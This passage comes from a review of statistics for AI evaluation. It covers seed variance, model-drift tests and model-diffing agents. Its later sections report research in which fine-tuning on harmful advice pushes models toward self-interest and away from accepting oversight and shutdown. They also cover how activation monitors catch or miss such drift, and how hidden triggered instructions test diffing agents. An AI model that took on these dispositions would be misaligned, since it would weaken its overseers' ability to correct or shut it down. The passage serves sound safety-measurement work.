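Wang explains the same problem in terms of independence. When a model samples its answers, the random variation on one question is independent of the variation on the others, so researchers can estimate the total noise from the question-level results. A training seed affects all the questions together, so that calculation no longer works.

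*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that learn to act in simulated mazes, gives a formula that combines the sources of variance. With questions in place of maze maps, the variance of a recipe's average score is

Var = σ²(seed)/*n*ₛ + σ²(seed × question)/(*n*ₛ*n*_q) + σ²(answer)/(*n*ₛ*n*_q*n*ᵣ) + σ²(question)/*n*_q,

where *n*ₛ is the number of training runs, *n*_q the number of questions and *n*ᵣ the number of answers per question. The seed × question term covers questions that one run happens to find easier than another run does. The last term matters only for claims that extend to new questions, and much of it cancels when two recipes face the same test.

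Adding questions reduces every term except the first. The table shows the approximate effect on the Greek benchmark, using a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds and a standard error of 1.7 points from 1,000 questions.

| Training runs | Questions | Standard error of the recipe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.2 |

The ratio of variation between training runs to variation from resampling one model's outputs differs widely from study to study. *Projected Distillation* (2026), which tests a way of training models on hard problems, reports a ratio of roughly fifty. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports 3.2 for an image generator trained with 25 seeds. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), three training runs had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, about the same as the noise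 from resampling answers. That estimate is very uncertain because it comes from three runs, and the true standard deviation could be as high as 1.9 points.

For years, researchers have studied how average scores vary between seeds. In 2021, Sellam and colleagues released 25 separately pretrained copies of BERT so that others could measure this variation. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) showed that two seeds can give the same accuracy but different individual predictions.

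Sellam and colleagues also devised the Multi-Bootstrap, which combines the two main sources of error without a formula. The researcher draws new sets of seeds and test questions from the available ones, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the difference between the recipes. After many such draws, the p-value is the share in which the difference has the wrong sign.

They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT by training on text with the gendered pronouns swapped. One added this text at the end of training, and the other used it from the start. Using it from the start seemed to reduce the bias further. The p-value was 0.005 when they redrew only the seeds, 0.053 when they redrew only the 60 occupations that served as test items, and 0.132 when they redrew both. The method needs a fair number of seeds, because three seeds allow only ten distinct draws.

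### What three runs per recipe can show

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, trained three models with each of two methods. Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The standard method trains them only on the masked tokens, and the corrective method also trains them to notice wrong tokens among the visible ones. The test was to repair short programs that contained one wrong token. These are the shares of programs repaired after one round of revision:

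| Method | Seed 42 | Seed 1234 | Seed 2025 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | 18.88% | 18.29% | 19.43% | 0.57 |
| Standard | 13.86% | 13.93% | 13.89% | 0.03 |

Every corrective model beat every standard model. Yet an exact two-sided Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores, gives p = 0.10.

No other result from three runs per method could give a lower p-value. If the method makes no difference, the corrective models are equally likely to take any three of the six places in the ranking, and there are (6 × 5 × 4)/(3 × 2 × 1) = 20 ways to choose three places out of six. The corrective models take the top three places in only one of these. A two-sided test also counts the case where they take the bottom three, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.10.

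With four runs per method, the minimum p-value falls to 2/70, or 0.029, and with five it falls to 2/252, or 0.008. A researcher who applied a Bonferroni correction for 36 comparisons would need at least seven runs per method to get a significant result, even if every run of one method outscored every run of the other in each comparison.

A p-value of 0.10 is therefore not evidence that the corrective method failed. Zhang and colleagues also ran Welch's t-test, which accounts for the size of the gap and allows the two methods to have different variances, and got p = 0.004. The 5-point gap is 12 times the typical standard deviation between seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

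The t-test assumes that each method's scores follow a bell curve, and three runs are too few to confirm this. The Greek runs, with two scores near 76 and one near 69, suggest that some recipes fail occasionally, which would violate the assumption. If one run in ten failed, a set of three runs would include no failures 73% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also compared one model of each kind on about 9,000 damaged programs and obtained a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻²⁹. The p-value applies to these two models, not to the training methods, because it comes from only one training run per method.

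This matters more for a smaller effect in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues tested whether also training on the correct visible tokens would hurt, again with one run per version. After four rounds of revision, the version with the extra training was 1.6 points worse (p = 0.040 over the programs). In the three-seed experiment, the typical standard deviation between seeds after four rounds was 0.6 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.84 points for the gap between two single runs. If the same figure holds here, the effect is 1.9 standard deviations and could be due to the seeds.

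### Pooling seed variation across recipes

Borrowing a noise estimate from other recipes in this way is much cheaper than repeating every recipe. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, did so systematically. They compared 54 tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens, by training a language model from scratch with each. They repeated the training with new seeds for only five of the tokenizers and pooled the results. The usual formula is

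*s*² = Σ(*n*ₖ − 1)*s*ₖ² / Σ(*n*ₖ − 1),

where *n*ₖ is the number of runs with tokenizer *k* and *s*ₖ is their standard deviation. The sum below the line, called the degrees of freedom, was seven, so the estimate took seven extra training runs. Repeating all 54 tokenizers even once would have taken 54.

Pooling also makes the estimate more precise. With three runs of one recipe, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it, or from 2.3 to 27.7 points for the Greek recipe. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs per recipe to detect a 6.3-point effect with 90% power, but the number needed could be anywhere from 3 to about 400, depending on where in this interval the true standard deviation lies. Pooling gives seven degrees of freedom, which narrows the interval to between 0.66 and 2.0 times the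 estimate.

Meister and colleagues measured their models in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode a byte of text, where lower is better. The pooled standard deviation was 0.0023 for a single language and 0.0012 for the average over 31 languages. For averages, they called a difference real if it was at least about twice the standard deviation of the gap between two runs, or roughly 0.0034. For single languages, the threshold was only one pooled standard deviation. About half of all pairs of models that differ only in their seed would exceed that threshold, so it is a weak test for comparing two models. Their main result, which concerns the spread across all 54 tokenizers, has better support because that spread exceeded the seed variation in all 31 languages.

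The method assumes that the other 49 tokenizers vary as much between seeds as the five that Meister and colleagues repeated. If some recipes are less stable than others, a pooled figure is too strict for the stable ones and allows false differences between the unstable ones. In the table from Zhang and colleagues, the corrective models varied more than 15 times as much as the standard ones, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the true variation were equal. After four rounds of revision, the standard models varied more.

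Seed variation also depends on the test. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten runs of the small language model RoBERTa had a standard deviation of 13.9 points of accuracy on one dataset and 2.2 on another. Meister and colleagues therefore estimated seed variation separately for each outcome. When they included 183 more languages, most of them absent from the training data, the seed variation for a single language was about six times as large.

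The seeds in the tokenizer study changed only the starting weights and left the order of the training data fixed. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) had the same limitation and treats the resulting spread as a lower bound on the full variation between seeds. The tokenizer study's thresholds are therefore probably too low, and a small difference that just passes them may still be noise.

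## Testing whether a deployed or fine-tuned model has changed

Users of a commercial model cannot repeat its training to see how much the results vary, as researchers can with their own models. The company may also replace the model without changing its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its best-known test used 500 questions such as whether 17077 is a prime number. GPT-4 got 97.6% right in March and 2.4% in June. Fortune reported a fall from 98% to 2% (Confino, 2023), and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

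### The dispute over prime numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". They tested the same versions of GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers. The March version nearly always guessed "prime", and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, probably through fine-tuning, but that the results were not evidence that it had lost a capability.

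Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composite numbers to their test. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy was 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June. The June version called about 99% of all the numbers composite, so it scored about the same as it would have by always answering "composite". The March result fits the critique less well, because 84.0% overall implies that the March version got about 70% of the composites right.

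The choice of composites probably explains the conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, which leaves only about 5% of the composites in the range. In March, GPT-4 could apparently recognise many numbers with small factors, but not products of two larger primes. So with this prompt, the June version was worse at a task the March version could partly do.

Much of the drop may reflect a change in whether GPT-4 wrote out its steps, so the drop does not show that the model had lost the ability. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%.

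The coding result had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that the online judge accepted as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When the researchers removed the extra text, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%.

The updated paper also includes a small null comparison, in which two runs of the same version of GPT-3.5 answered an opinion survey. The runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers changed, much more than the sampling noise.

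### Detecting that something has changed

Sometimes people only need to detect whether a service has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a test of the null hypothesis that the service runs the same weights both times it is tested. This hypothesis makes sense here because an untouched service runs the same weights, but it is useless for comparing two models that are known to differ.

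*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect model changes using the log probabilities that some services report for the most likely next tokens. The method sends the letter "x" repeatedly on two occasions, averages each token's log probability on each occasion, and measures how much the averages differ. Other traffic on a server makes these numbers fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers also compared each of five open models with itself 1,000 times. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

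They then checked 189 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) every hour for over four months, making about 375,000 comparisons. Testing at the 0.05 level would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms even if no model had changed. The researchers therefore reported a change only when the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms.

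The researchers found 37 suspected changes. The providers they had asked about earlier cases either did not reply or would not give details, so nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software or hardware.

### Measuring drift in a disposition

Safety testers need to know how a model has changed, for example whether it has become more willing to help with crimes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls a stable tendency like this a disposition and measures how much fine-tuning changes it.

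The test uses stems, each a question about one disposition, such as whether the model would let its operator shut it down. Thirty stems cover self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down resources or access its task does not need, and thirty cover acceptance of human oversight. Each stem has six paraphrases. Another 35 questions are harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench and have no paraphrases. Each model answers every question twice, and another language model labels each answer as aligned or not. Kaplan then pairs two models' answers by question and reports the difference in their rates of aligned answers, in percentage points.

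Kaplan treats the six paraphrases of each stem as a cluster and computes confidence intervals by resampling whole stems 10,000 times. The correlation between paraphrases tripled the variance in some comparisons, so intervals computed as if every answer were independent would have been about 40% too narrow in those comparisons. For the same reason, an evaluation with eight questions has only eight independent units, however many replies researchers collect for each question.

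Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions to produce drift on purpose. Kaplan varied the share of subtly harmful answers (the "dose") from 0% to 100% while keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. The baseline is the model trained only on correct answers, because fine-tuning itself can have large side effects. When Qwen answered without reasoning first, training on only correct answers cut its refusal rate for harmful requests by 31 points.

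### How much the readings move when nothing has changed

As a null comparison, Kaplan compared each model's two sets of answers with each other. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the difference between the two self-interest readings averaged 0.6 points, and its typical size was about 3 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. It excluded zero in one case for oversight and in none for harmful requests.

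This null comparison covers only the randomness of the answers. Kaplan also retrained three models with new seeds, and their results agreed with the originals within the intervals. But three pairs is a small sample, and the jailbreak study showed that copies trained with different seeds can fail on different prompts. Running the same model on another server changed its reading by up to about 3 points.

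The smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors.

| Model | Aligned answers on self-interest | Smallest detectable drift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | about 95% | about 3 points |
| Qwen, reasoning off | about 85% | 6.5 to 8 points |
| Llama | about 63% | 8 to 11 points |

The test is most precise for Qwen with reasoning on because its answers vary little, as nearly all of them are aligned. With only 35 harmful requests, the test can detect drifts of 11 to 23 points.

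### Noise from the judge

In each of Kaplan's self-interest comparisons, inconsistent labels from the classifier accounted for 2% to 16% of the variance, and the models' randomness accounted for 73% to 96%. The rest came from real differences that varied between questions. Kaplan's earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), used a judge that rated answers on a seven-point scale and found that its inconsistency accounted for a similar share, 8% to 12%. In both designs, adding questions improves precision much more than using a more consistent judge.

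Judge noise matters more when the answers are nearly equal in quality and the judge has to pick a winner. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two OpenAI models 29 pairs of good answers and asked for the better one 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the same judge's majority verdict for that pair. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on only 76% of pairs. When the same judges scored each answer separately, the average scores of the two sets of answers did not differ significantly. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reran its judge ten times and found noise about as large as typical gaps between neighbouring models.

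Labelling the same answers twice shows only whether a judge is consistent. Messing found that the choice of judge can matter far more. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when the same judge rates a model before and after a change, provided the biases affect both versions equally. The null comparison doesn't test that condition, because both sets of answers come from the same model.

Some results in Kaplan's data depend on whether the analysis includes answers that misunderstood the question and took no position, which the classifier labeled anyway. With these answers included, training on correct advice seemed to make Qwen 5.0 points more aligned when reasoning was off, and the interval excluded zero. Without them, the gain was 2.5 points and not significant. The effects of harmful medical advice were similar in size either way.

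### A change that the overall score missed

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader test with 47 stems across seven dimensions of alignment. The Qwen model trained entirely on harmful advice had an overall aligned rate 2.6 points below its baseline, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. That score alone would have indicated no change, but the aligned rate had fallen by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on oversight. The oversight result was borderline.

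Averaging diluted these effects. If two of seven equally weighted dimensions fall by 17 points and the rest don't change, the average falls by about 5 points, roughly half the width of the interval.

Checking seven dimensions separately tends to overstate the largest change, because the estimates are noisy. Kaplan therefore wrote new stems for the two dimensions that had moved most. With the new stems, self-interest fell by 12.1 points, still clearly different from zero but a third less than before. The drop in oversight was small and not robust.

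### Drift with reasoning on and off

Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an operator can switch this off. Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned weights with reasoning on and off. Kaplan also took internal readings, using a method from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026).

The method finds a direction in the activations for each of seven traits, such as honesty and power-seeking. The researchers give the original model instructions that express a trait and instructions that contradict it, then subtract one set of average activations from the other. After fine-tuning, they run 115 neutral prompts and measure how far the average activation *h* has moved along the trait's direction *d*:

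shift = (*h*(after) − *h*(before)) · *d*, with *d* scaled to length one.

The table gives Kaplan's results for self-interest, relative to the model trained on correct advice. The last column shows the power-seeking reading as a fraction of its shift at the 100% dose.

| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen, internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 20% |
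| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers barely changed until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, and so did the internal reading. Answers to new medical questions differed in the same way. When the harmful share was 75%, Qwen gave harmful advice on 2% of these questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

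In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the self-interest drift in the answers from 20.9 points to 4.7. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots also seemed to remove some of the drift, but that result is less certain.

Kaplan considers three explanations, which could all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how Qwen answers directly. Reasoning may also give Qwen's original safety training more influence. Finally, reasoning moves every version towards the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences to show, although this could hardly hide a drift of 30 points.

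The model might also have reached a misaligned position in its reasoning and then given an acceptable answer, but Kaplan found this pattern in fewer than 2% of replies.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

The 75% dose had no significant effect on self-interest with reasoning on. That result alone doesn't show whether the drift was tiny or the test was too imprecise to detect it. For example, the 25% dose with reasoning off had a nonsignificant effect of −4.7 points, but the 50% dose produced a drift of 15 points, so the smaller dose probably had a real effect that 30 stems were too few to confirm.

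Equivalence testing reverses the usual null hypothesis of no difference. The researcher chooses a margin *m*, the smallest difference that would matter, and takes as the null hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large in either direction. Two one-sided tests follow, one against a true difference of −*m* or lower and the other against *m* or higher. If both reject at the 0.05 level, the researcher concludes that the models are equivalent within ±*m*. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −*m* and *m*. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

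| Self-interest comparison | Difference | 90% interval | Equivalent within ±5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% dose | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | Yes |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% dose | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | No |
| Llama, correct advice against original model | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | No |

None of these three differences is significant, but only the first supports a claim that any drift is small. Its interval still does not account for the variation of up to 3 points between servers. The claim also applies only with reasoning on, since the same weights drifted by 30 points with reasoning off.

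A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler et al., 2026) describes a paired test that can detect accuracy losses of 0.3%, which many users would not notice.

Kaplan's earlier paper tested speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them by a rule that leaves the output probabilities unchanged. This is a null comparison, so the quality rating should not change, but on Llama it fell by 0.14 points, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.01, inside the chosen margin of 0.3. Kaplan could not determine the cause. This may be a false alarm, because the paper has four such null readings, and the chance that at least one of four independent ones is significant is about 19%.

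A researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can always pick one wide enough for the models to pass. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of 5 points in advance because the groups of models it compared differed by 30 to 48 points. Kaplan's drift study did not fix a margin in advance. It gives the smallest margin that each result supports, which is 2.9 points for the 75% dose with reasoning on. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also reports the smallest margin its data support.

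Equivalence claims are common for compressed models, whose makers store the weights at lower precision to save memory. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 such claims and found that none had stated a margin in advance. Singh also gives a formula for the number of questions needed:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × *d* / *m*²,

where *d* is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. For MMLU, *d* is typically 14%, so a 2-point margin takes 2,164 questions and a 1-point margin takes four times as many.

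Singh intends these numbers to give 80% power when the models are equal, but the power is only about 60% because both one-sided tests have to succeed. Reaching 80% requires replacing 0.84 with 1.28, which raises the first number to about 3,000. If the models differ slightly, the tests need even more questions.

A model's average accuracy can stay the same even when many of its answers change. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145, they got different questions right.

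### When behaviour and internal readings disagree

When 75% of the training data was harmful, Qwen's internal reading had moved most of the way to its value at 100%, but its answers with reasoning on had hardly changed. A researcher who saw only the answers might have wrongly concluded that Qwen resists harmful training until 90% of the data is harmful, and one who saw both might have wrongly dismissed the internal reading as an artefact.

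Both measurements could be right, because they were taken at different points. Kaplan took the internal readings on the prompt, before the model generated any reasoning, so they could not include the reasoning's effect on the answer. Turning reasoning off made the two measurements comparable. In that experiment, the behavioural drift and the internal reading were both at 71% of their full size at the 75% dose.

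This agreement does not show that the internal reading measures power-seeking specifically. Training on correct advice moved the reading, and harmful content moved it further by about half as much. Yet the model trained on correct advice gave answers on self-interest that were no less aligned. Someone who compared the model trained on harmful content only with the original could have reported a shift towards power-seeking that came mostly from fine-tuning itself.

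Nghiem and colleagues found a similar problem when they reduced their seven readings to one. Two fine-tuned Llama models had moved about equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. With all seven readings, their monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints from three datasets it had not seen and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. The 468 checkpoints came from only 36 training runs, so these rates are less certain than they would be if the checkpoints were independent.

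The training seed also adds noise to the internal readings. In Kaplan's study, choosing different test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%, but two Qwen models trained on the same harmful data with different seeds differed by 16% of the full shift on power-seeking and 22% on confidence. The power-seeking reading at the 75% dose was 71%, well above the 16% difference between seeds. At the 25% dose it was 20%, only slightly above that difference, so a single training run is weak evidence of an internal change at that dose.

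## Language models that search for behavioural differences

Kaplan's drift test measures dispositions that a researcher chose in advance, so it can miss changes that nobody thought to look for. Some researchers instead have a language model read answers from two models, or question both of them, and describe the differences in plain words, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". Because this needs only the models' outputs, Barez and colleagues consider it desirable for commercial models whose weights are not public.

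A language model could describe a practically unlimited number of differences, and it chooses which ones to pursue after seeing some of the answers. Both facts make false discoveries more likely.

### Summarising differences across many answers

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues gave two models 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and collected one answer per prompt from each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash described the differences within each pair of answers. Software then grouped similar descriptions into clusters, ignoring which model each description referred to, and Gemini summarised each cluster as one hypothesis. Each hypothesis names the model that most descriptions in its cluster referred to. The researchers dropped clusters in which fewer than 65% of the descriptions referred to the same model.

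The 65% rule filters out chance differences much better in large clusters than in small ones. If the two models were identical, each description would be equally likely to point to either model. Assuming the descriptions are independent, a cluster of 20 would still reach 65% in one direction or the other about 26% of the time, and a cluster of 100 about 0.4% of the time.

Next, a judge (again Gemini 2.5 Flash) sees a hypothesis and a pair of answers in random order. It decides which answer fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does, without knowing which model the hypothesis names. The researchers first ran the judge on the original 1,000 pairs and discarded hypotheses that its verdicts contradicted. This step cannot remove a chance pattern, because the pattern really is present in the answers that suggested it. They then ran the judge on answers to 500 new prompts and calculated two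 numbers:

frequency = (prompts where the behaviour appears) / (all prompts)

accuracy = (prompts where the judge picks the named model) / (prompts where the behaviour appears).

A hypothesis that came from noise should have an accuracy of about 50% on new prompts. The accuracy needed to count as evidence depends on the hypothesis's frequency. In a comparison of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that the copy gives harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4%, or 17 prompts, and an accuracy of 100%. Chance would produce 17 correct verdicts out of 17 about once in 131,000 tries.

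Kempf and colleagues also tested an SAE-based method. It feeds both models' answers to a third model and looks for latents that are active more often on one set of answers. One of its hypotheses was that the fine-tuned copy uses more pronouns and promotes aggressive growth strategies. This hypothesis also applied to 17 prompts and was correct on 14 of them (82.4%), which gives a p-value of 0.006. The method generates 40 hypotheses per pair of models, so the result would not pass a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests, which requires a p-value below 0.00125.

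An earlier type of score multiplied frequency by (2 × accuracy − 1), which can hide differences in the strength of evidence. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts with perfect accuracy scores 0.1, and so does one that applies to every prompt with 55% accuracy. On 500 prompts, the first would have 50 correct verdicts out of 50, and the second would have 275 out of 500. Chance alone would match or exceed the second result about 1.4% of the time.

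Direct counts confirmed several of the findings without a judge. The fine-tuned Qwen's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. Between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

Kempf and colleagues did not run the method on two copies of one model, and they do not report a false discovery rate. Average accuracy is a poor substitute for that rate, because an accuracy near 60% can come from noise or from a real but modest difference, and only a test of each hypothesis can separate them. For the two Gemini versions, the hypotheses from the clustering method had an average accuracy of only 63.4%. Yet one of them, that the newer version uses clearer headings and sections, had an accuracy of 70% on 437 prompts, which chance would almost never produce.

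The method can also miss real differences. Another comparison paired Google's Gemma 2 9B with a copy that other researchers had trained to assume the user is a woman. Neither the clustering method nor the SAE method found this assumption. Both found shorter and poorer answers instead, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing the assumption. The researchers sampled 200 answers per model to each of those 57 prompts, and both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them.

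The judge was inconsistent on this question too. It classified one answer that advised modest dress "especially for women" as assuming a female user, but classified another with nearly the same wording as neutral.

### An agent that questions both models

A fixed set of prompts will miss behaviour that it rarely triggers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore built a "diffing agent" that writes its own prompts, and described it in a research update on the Alignment Forum.

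The team ran the agent from 50 different starting prompts, each an everyday request such as writing a Python function that reverses a string. A run lasts at most ten turns, in which the agent sends prompts to both models and reads up to five answers from each, without seeing their reasoning. It then reports a difference, with its evidence, or reports that it found none. The agent is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has evidence at the 5% significance level, and is warned about random variation, confirmation bias and small samples.

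These instructions do not replace a statistical test. Suppose both models show some feature in half of their answers. With five answers from each, the feature will appear by chance in all five from one model and none from the other about once in 500 tries. An agent that notices dozens of features per prompt, such as length, layout, tone and names, could easily find such a split within ten turns.

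The team ran a null comparison, in which the agent compared a model with itself. The team describes the false positive rate as generally low and expects that more work could reduce it further. If each run had a 5% chance of a false report, 50 runs would produce 2.5 false reports on average. Even 50 runs without a false report would rule out only rates above about 6%.

Fifty runs on pairs of different Gemini models gave nearly 50 findings, so 2.5 false reports would be a small share of them. In one finding, Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the hero Elias Thorne when asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the three most interesting findings for each pair, and the team says the findings held up in spot checks.

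The agent can find a real difference but describe it too broadly. Comparing identical models cannot show how often this happens, so the team gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition, such as writing in British English when the prompt mentions an animal. Software inserted the instruction only when the condition held, so that the copies would otherwise behave alike. The team tried seven conditions with three behaviours and gave the agent half a point for identifying the condition and half a point for identifying the behaviour.

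The agent was much better at identifying the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. In a related test, one model used different indentation in Python code only when the prompt mentioned an animal, but the agent reported that the indentation differed in general, which is false for most prompts.

In another run, the agent reported that only one of the two copies acknowledged the name Gemini, a difference unrelated to the hidden instruction. It could be due to chance or a real side effect of the set-up, and the scoring cannot distinguish between these. The agent also examined the Gemma copy with the assumption about gender. It missed the assumption and, like the methods in the earlier study, reported differences in length and formatting.

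The team expects that checking each hypothesis in a separate agent run would substantially reduce false positives. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that similarly separates proposing a difference from checking it. The method divides the prompts into two sets and shows a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one set. The model proposes a difference, which then has to pass a statistical test on the other set. All answers to the same prompt stay in the same set, because otherwise a quirk of one prompt could both suggest a difference and seem to confirm it.

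### How often unchecked searches are wrong

Madras and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, measured false discovery rates for language models that search for patterns in behaviour. Their tasks concern a single target model, so the rates apply to searches for differences between two models only by analogy.

In one of the five tasks, the search looked for dishes for which the target model writes shorter recipes in English than in French. In another, it looked for contested topics that the model discusses without hedging words. The other three tasks were about when image models draw orange cats, draw people as right-handed, and correctly complete a half-drawn symmetrical pattern. Three different models ran the search in the recipe task, so there were seven settings in total.

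The researchers tested five search methods from earlier work:

- **Self-report** asks the target model to describe its own behaviour.
- **Uniform probing** spreads prompts evenly over a fixed list of categories.
- **Repeated-sample probing** covers fewer categories and takes several answers per prompt.
- **Adaptive red teaming** sends small batches of edge cases and bases each batch on the previous answers.
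- **The investigator agent** keeps a log of all prompts and answers and uses it to plan each batch and write the final hypotheses.

None of these methods includes a statistical test. Their estimated false discovery rates were as follows.

| Search method | Text average | Image average | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Uniform probing | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
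| Repeated-sample probing | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Investigator agent | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

Averaged over tasks, the rates range from about 0.4 to over 0.8, but individual settings vary much more. On the recipe task, adaptive red teaming had a rate of 0.83 when Gemini 3.5 Flash ran the search and 0.08 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The investigator agent's rate was instead lower with Gemini (0.19) than with Claude (0.45). A low rate for one combination of method and model is therefore weak evidence that another combination will have a low rate.

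Many of the false claims were plausible. An investigator agent reported that OpenAI's gpt-image-2 completes half-drawn Chinese characters correctly less than 90% of the time, but in a fresh test gpt-image-2 succeeded on 95 out of 100. The model also listed complex patterns and coloured backgrounds as weaknesses of its own, but then completed 99 out of 100 such images.

The false discovery rates for two-model searches could be higher or lower, depending on how many of the candidate differences are real. They would probably be higher for two nearly identical checkpoints than for two models from different companies. The rates also depend on whether a method can report nothing. The five methods returned about 7.5 patterns per run in almost every text setting, which suggests that they usually reported as many as they were allowed, while the diffing agent can stop without a finding.

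### Why an adaptive search breaks ordinary tests

A significance test at the end of such a search does not solve the problem, because ordinary tests assume the researcher fixed the hypothesis and the amount of data beforehand.

Testing a hypothesis on the same answers that suggested it makes the p-value too small. Fresh answers fix this, but when the search stops may still depend on the results. Testing all the answers so far after each of ten equal batches, and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, gives about a 19% chance of a false positive.

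Hypotheses from one search also tend to overlap. "Shorter recipes for desserts" and "shorter recipes for cakes" will often be true or false together, and the proof behind the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does not cover every form of dependence. The usual corrections also require the number of hypotheses in advance, but that number is set during the search.

### E-values and the e-BH rule

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null. An e-value is like the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null at fair odds. If the null is true, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20.

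Madras and colleagues calculate e-values from p-values with the formula

*e* = κ*p*^(κ−1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses beforehand. Under the null, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of *e* over that range is exactly 1. With κ = 0.5, the formula becomes *e* = 0.5/√*p*.

| p-value | e-value (κ = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
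| 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 |
| 0.001 | 15.8 |
| 0.000025 | 100 |

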